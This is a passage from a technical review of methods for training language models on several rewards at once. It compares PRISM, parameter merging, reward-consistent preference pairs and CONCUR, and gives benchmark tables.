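which is the ideal policy for the weighted sum. (This holds for whole responses, and combining logits token by token only approximates it.) PRISM therefore can't remove a real trade-off between rewards. Its advantage has to come from the negative policy or from easier training, since rewards no longer cancel inside one advantage. They can still interfere through the network, because the updates for every reward change the same shared parameters.

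Liang and colleagues tested PRISM on models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. On two science benchmarks, its overall score was 62.7 for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, compared with 45.0 for the best alternative. Much of this gain came from formatting. On GPQA, the harder benchmark, the rate of correct formatting was 81% with PRISM and 28% with the best alternative, while accuracy was 33% and 31%. PRISM led by 0.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B. Liang and colleagues report a lead of 8.0 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but one of the averages used to calculate it doesn't match the other figures in its row, and correcting it reduces the lead to about 2.6 points.

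The memory and computation needed to run PRISM grow in proportion to the number of policies, so three rewards require four passes per token, though the passes can run in parallel.

Merging avoids this cost. The developer trains a separate model for each reward from the same starting point and then combines the changes in their parameters:

merged model = starting model + ω₁ × (change from reward 1) + ω₂ × (change from reward 2).

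The best-known version is Rewarded Soups, whose weights add up to 1. It needs a training run for every reward, but the result is a single model of ordinary size, and the developer can try new weights without retraining. *To Mix or To Merge* found almost the same average performance for merging and joint training. Xu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency*, found the same with a Llama 3 model and two objectives:

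| Method | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training on mixed data | 56.2% | 71.1% | 63.6% |
| Merged parameters | 60.4% | 67.3% | 63.9% |
| Separate models with combined outputs | 67.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% |

Combining outputs during generation, as PRISM also does, beat merging on both objectives here, but PRISM's own experiments didn't include a merged model. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) also reports that a single policy that adjusts to the stated preferences got better results than Rewarded Soups.

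When models trained for different objectives are merged, the parameter changes that help one objective may damage another. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation*, add a penalty that makes each model's parameter changes statistically independent of those from earlier models. They also let every merging weight range from 0 to 1, so the merged model can include two models' changes in full instead of half of each. On LLaMA2-7B, they report better trade-offs than Rewarded Soups, but the improvement could come partly from the larger combined changes.

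The reasoning behind the penalty is doubtful. Xu, Wu and colleagues treat a large positive inner product between two objectives' gradients as interference, but it normally means that training on one objective helps the other. A penalty on all dependence could therefore remove useful as well as harmful overlap. *To Mix or To Merge* found overlap between domains that mostly helped one another.

### Choosing consistent training data

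Developers who train on preference pairs can check for conflicts between objectives before training begins. A preferred response may be more helpful than the rejected one but also more harmful, so a model trained on the pair learns both. Xu, Tong and colleagues call a pair reward-consistent if the preferred response scores higher on every objective. In the public dataset HelpSteer2, 60% of pairs were not reward-consistent for helpfulness and harmlessness.

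They first tried filtering. Starting from a model they had trained to be harmless, they used DPO to make it more helpful, with different parts of the UltraFeedback dataset:

| Training data | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| All pairs | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Inconsistent pairs only | 43.1% | 74.1% |
| Consistent pairs only | 91.0% | 43.4% |
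| New consistent pairs | 84.4% | 71.1% |

Filtering preserved harmlessness but lost about four-fifths of the gain in helpfulness, perhaps partly because it left fewer pairs. The last row shows the full method, reward consistency sampling. A model writes eight new responses to each prompt, and reward models score these and the original two on every objective. The method keeps only consistent pairs and chooses the one with the largest gap in helpfulness. For training on both objectives at once, it chooses the pair with the largest gap in the weighted sum.

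In that joint setting, better candidates and scoring accounted for nearly all of the gain in harmlessness, while consistency mainly improved helpfulness. Ordinary mixed data gave 56.2% harmless responses and a helpfulness win rate of 71.1%. Sampling new responses and pairing those with the highest and lowest average scores gave 94.0% harmless responses and a 70.1% win rate. Also requiring consistency raised these to 96.3% and 77.0%.

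Consistent pairs become rarer as objectives are added. If the objectives are independent, one of two random responses is better on both objectives half the time when there are two, but better on all of them only one time in eight when there are four. Developers have to sample more responses or relax the rule. Xu, Tong and colleagues found that including a small share of slightly inconsistent pairs could improve helpfulness with little downside, but harmlessness declined when the share exceeded 20%. The method also depends on the reward models, so an error they share can make a bad pair look consistent.

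Developers can also choose which comparisons to collect. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) reports that its method for choosing them had the highest average reward in all nine settings tested, and the best score on the weakest objective in seven of them.

### Keeping secondary rewards in line

Conditioned rewards, which count a quality such as brevity only when the answer is good enough, still leave a problem once the model does well. Leng and colleagues give an example with eight correct responses, one of which has a length score 0.01 lower than the rest. When each reward is normalized separately, that response gets −2.47. In a group with four right and four wrong answers, where only the right answers earn the length reward, each wrong answer gets −1.87. Separate normalization can therefore penalize a trivial difference in length more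 than a wrong answer.

Their method, CONCUR, changes the normalized scores of the secondary reward as little as possible while meeting two conditions. Responses with the maximum main score must have equal secondary scores, and a response with a higher main score can't have a lower secondary score. The calculation has two steps, shown here for four hypothetical responses:

| Main score | Normalized length score | After averaging at the maximum | After restoring the order |
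|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.15 |
| 1.0 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 1.34 | 1.34 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.45 |

The first step replaces the length scores of the two best responses with their average. The third response then has a higher length score than both, although its main score is lower, so the second step averages all three. CONCUR adds the adjusted scores to the main reward with the original weights and needs no extra gradients.

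The table compares CONCUR with GDPO in Leng and colleagues' experiments. Each cell gives the GDPO score, then the CONCUR score.

| Model | Mathematics | Writing | All 15 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 41.3, 48.8 | 62.3, 68.6 | 54.3, 58.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 46.6, 56.4 | 66.2, 73.6 | 58.4, 64.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT | 50.2, 56.5 | 58.6, 61.5 | 53.9, 59.1 |

In mathematics, CONCUR gets this result largely because training no longer favors shorter correct answers. A correct answer always has the maximum main score, so all correct answers to a problem get the same length score. The length scores of correct answers fell during training. Removing the secondary rewards raised mathematics scores by more than seven points on every model, but it lowered writing scores by more than four, while CONCUR raised them.

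A variant of CONCUR keeps the secondary reward active when the main reward is at its maximum, provided the two tend to agree below that maximum. Its average score was within one point of the standard version's on every model. However, it can't restore brevity in mathematics, because this agreement can't be measured when answers are scored only as right or wrong. A developer who wants short correct answers would do better with a conditioned reward that still distinguishes among correct answers.

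The writing results depend partly on the judge. The language model that scored the outputs for the table also supplied rewards during training. With a judge from another model family, CONCUR's writing gains were smaller, and on OLMo it scored below five of the seven existing methods.

### Matching the method to the cause

The methods address different causes of interference, so a team needs some idea of the cause before choosing one.

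| Cause | Methods | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scale: one reward varies much more than another | GDPO, SAW | An easily earned reward can still dominate |
| Conflict: rewards favor different responses, or different parts of one | Reward-consistent pairs, MRTPO | Consistent pairs can be rare, and some rewards don't belong to particular tokens |
| Difficulty: one reward is much easier to earn | Conditioned rewards, CONCUR, COVER | Each gives up some of the easier reward |
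| Shared parameters: learning one skill disturbs another | PCGrad, MGDA, CAGrad, merging, PRISM | Extra computation, and interference that arises without conflicting gradients |

In Lu and Jiang's mathematics runs, for example, scale is an unlikely cause because every reward is either 0 or 1. They also measured little conflict between gradients. The most likely cause is difficulty, since a short answer is easier to produce than a correct one. That would explain why most of the nine methods helped so little on the Qwen2.5 models, and it suggests trying a conditioned reward, which the comparison did not include.

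Researchers who test a competitor's method as a baseline tend to find smaller benefits than its designers did. GDPO beat GRPO in its designers' tool-calling tests, but in Leng and colleagues' experiments it beat GRPO on only one of three models, by 0.5 points, and trailed by 0.4 and 1.4 points on the others. These comparisons are also biased, because researchers have more reason to tune their own method than a baseline.

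Methods that act on different parts of training can also work together. When Zhai and colleagues added SAW's weights to MRTPO on the database task, average accuracy rose by another 0.3 to 0.4 points. Without MRTPO, adding SAW to GDPO lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on the smaller model and raised it by 0.7 on the larger one.
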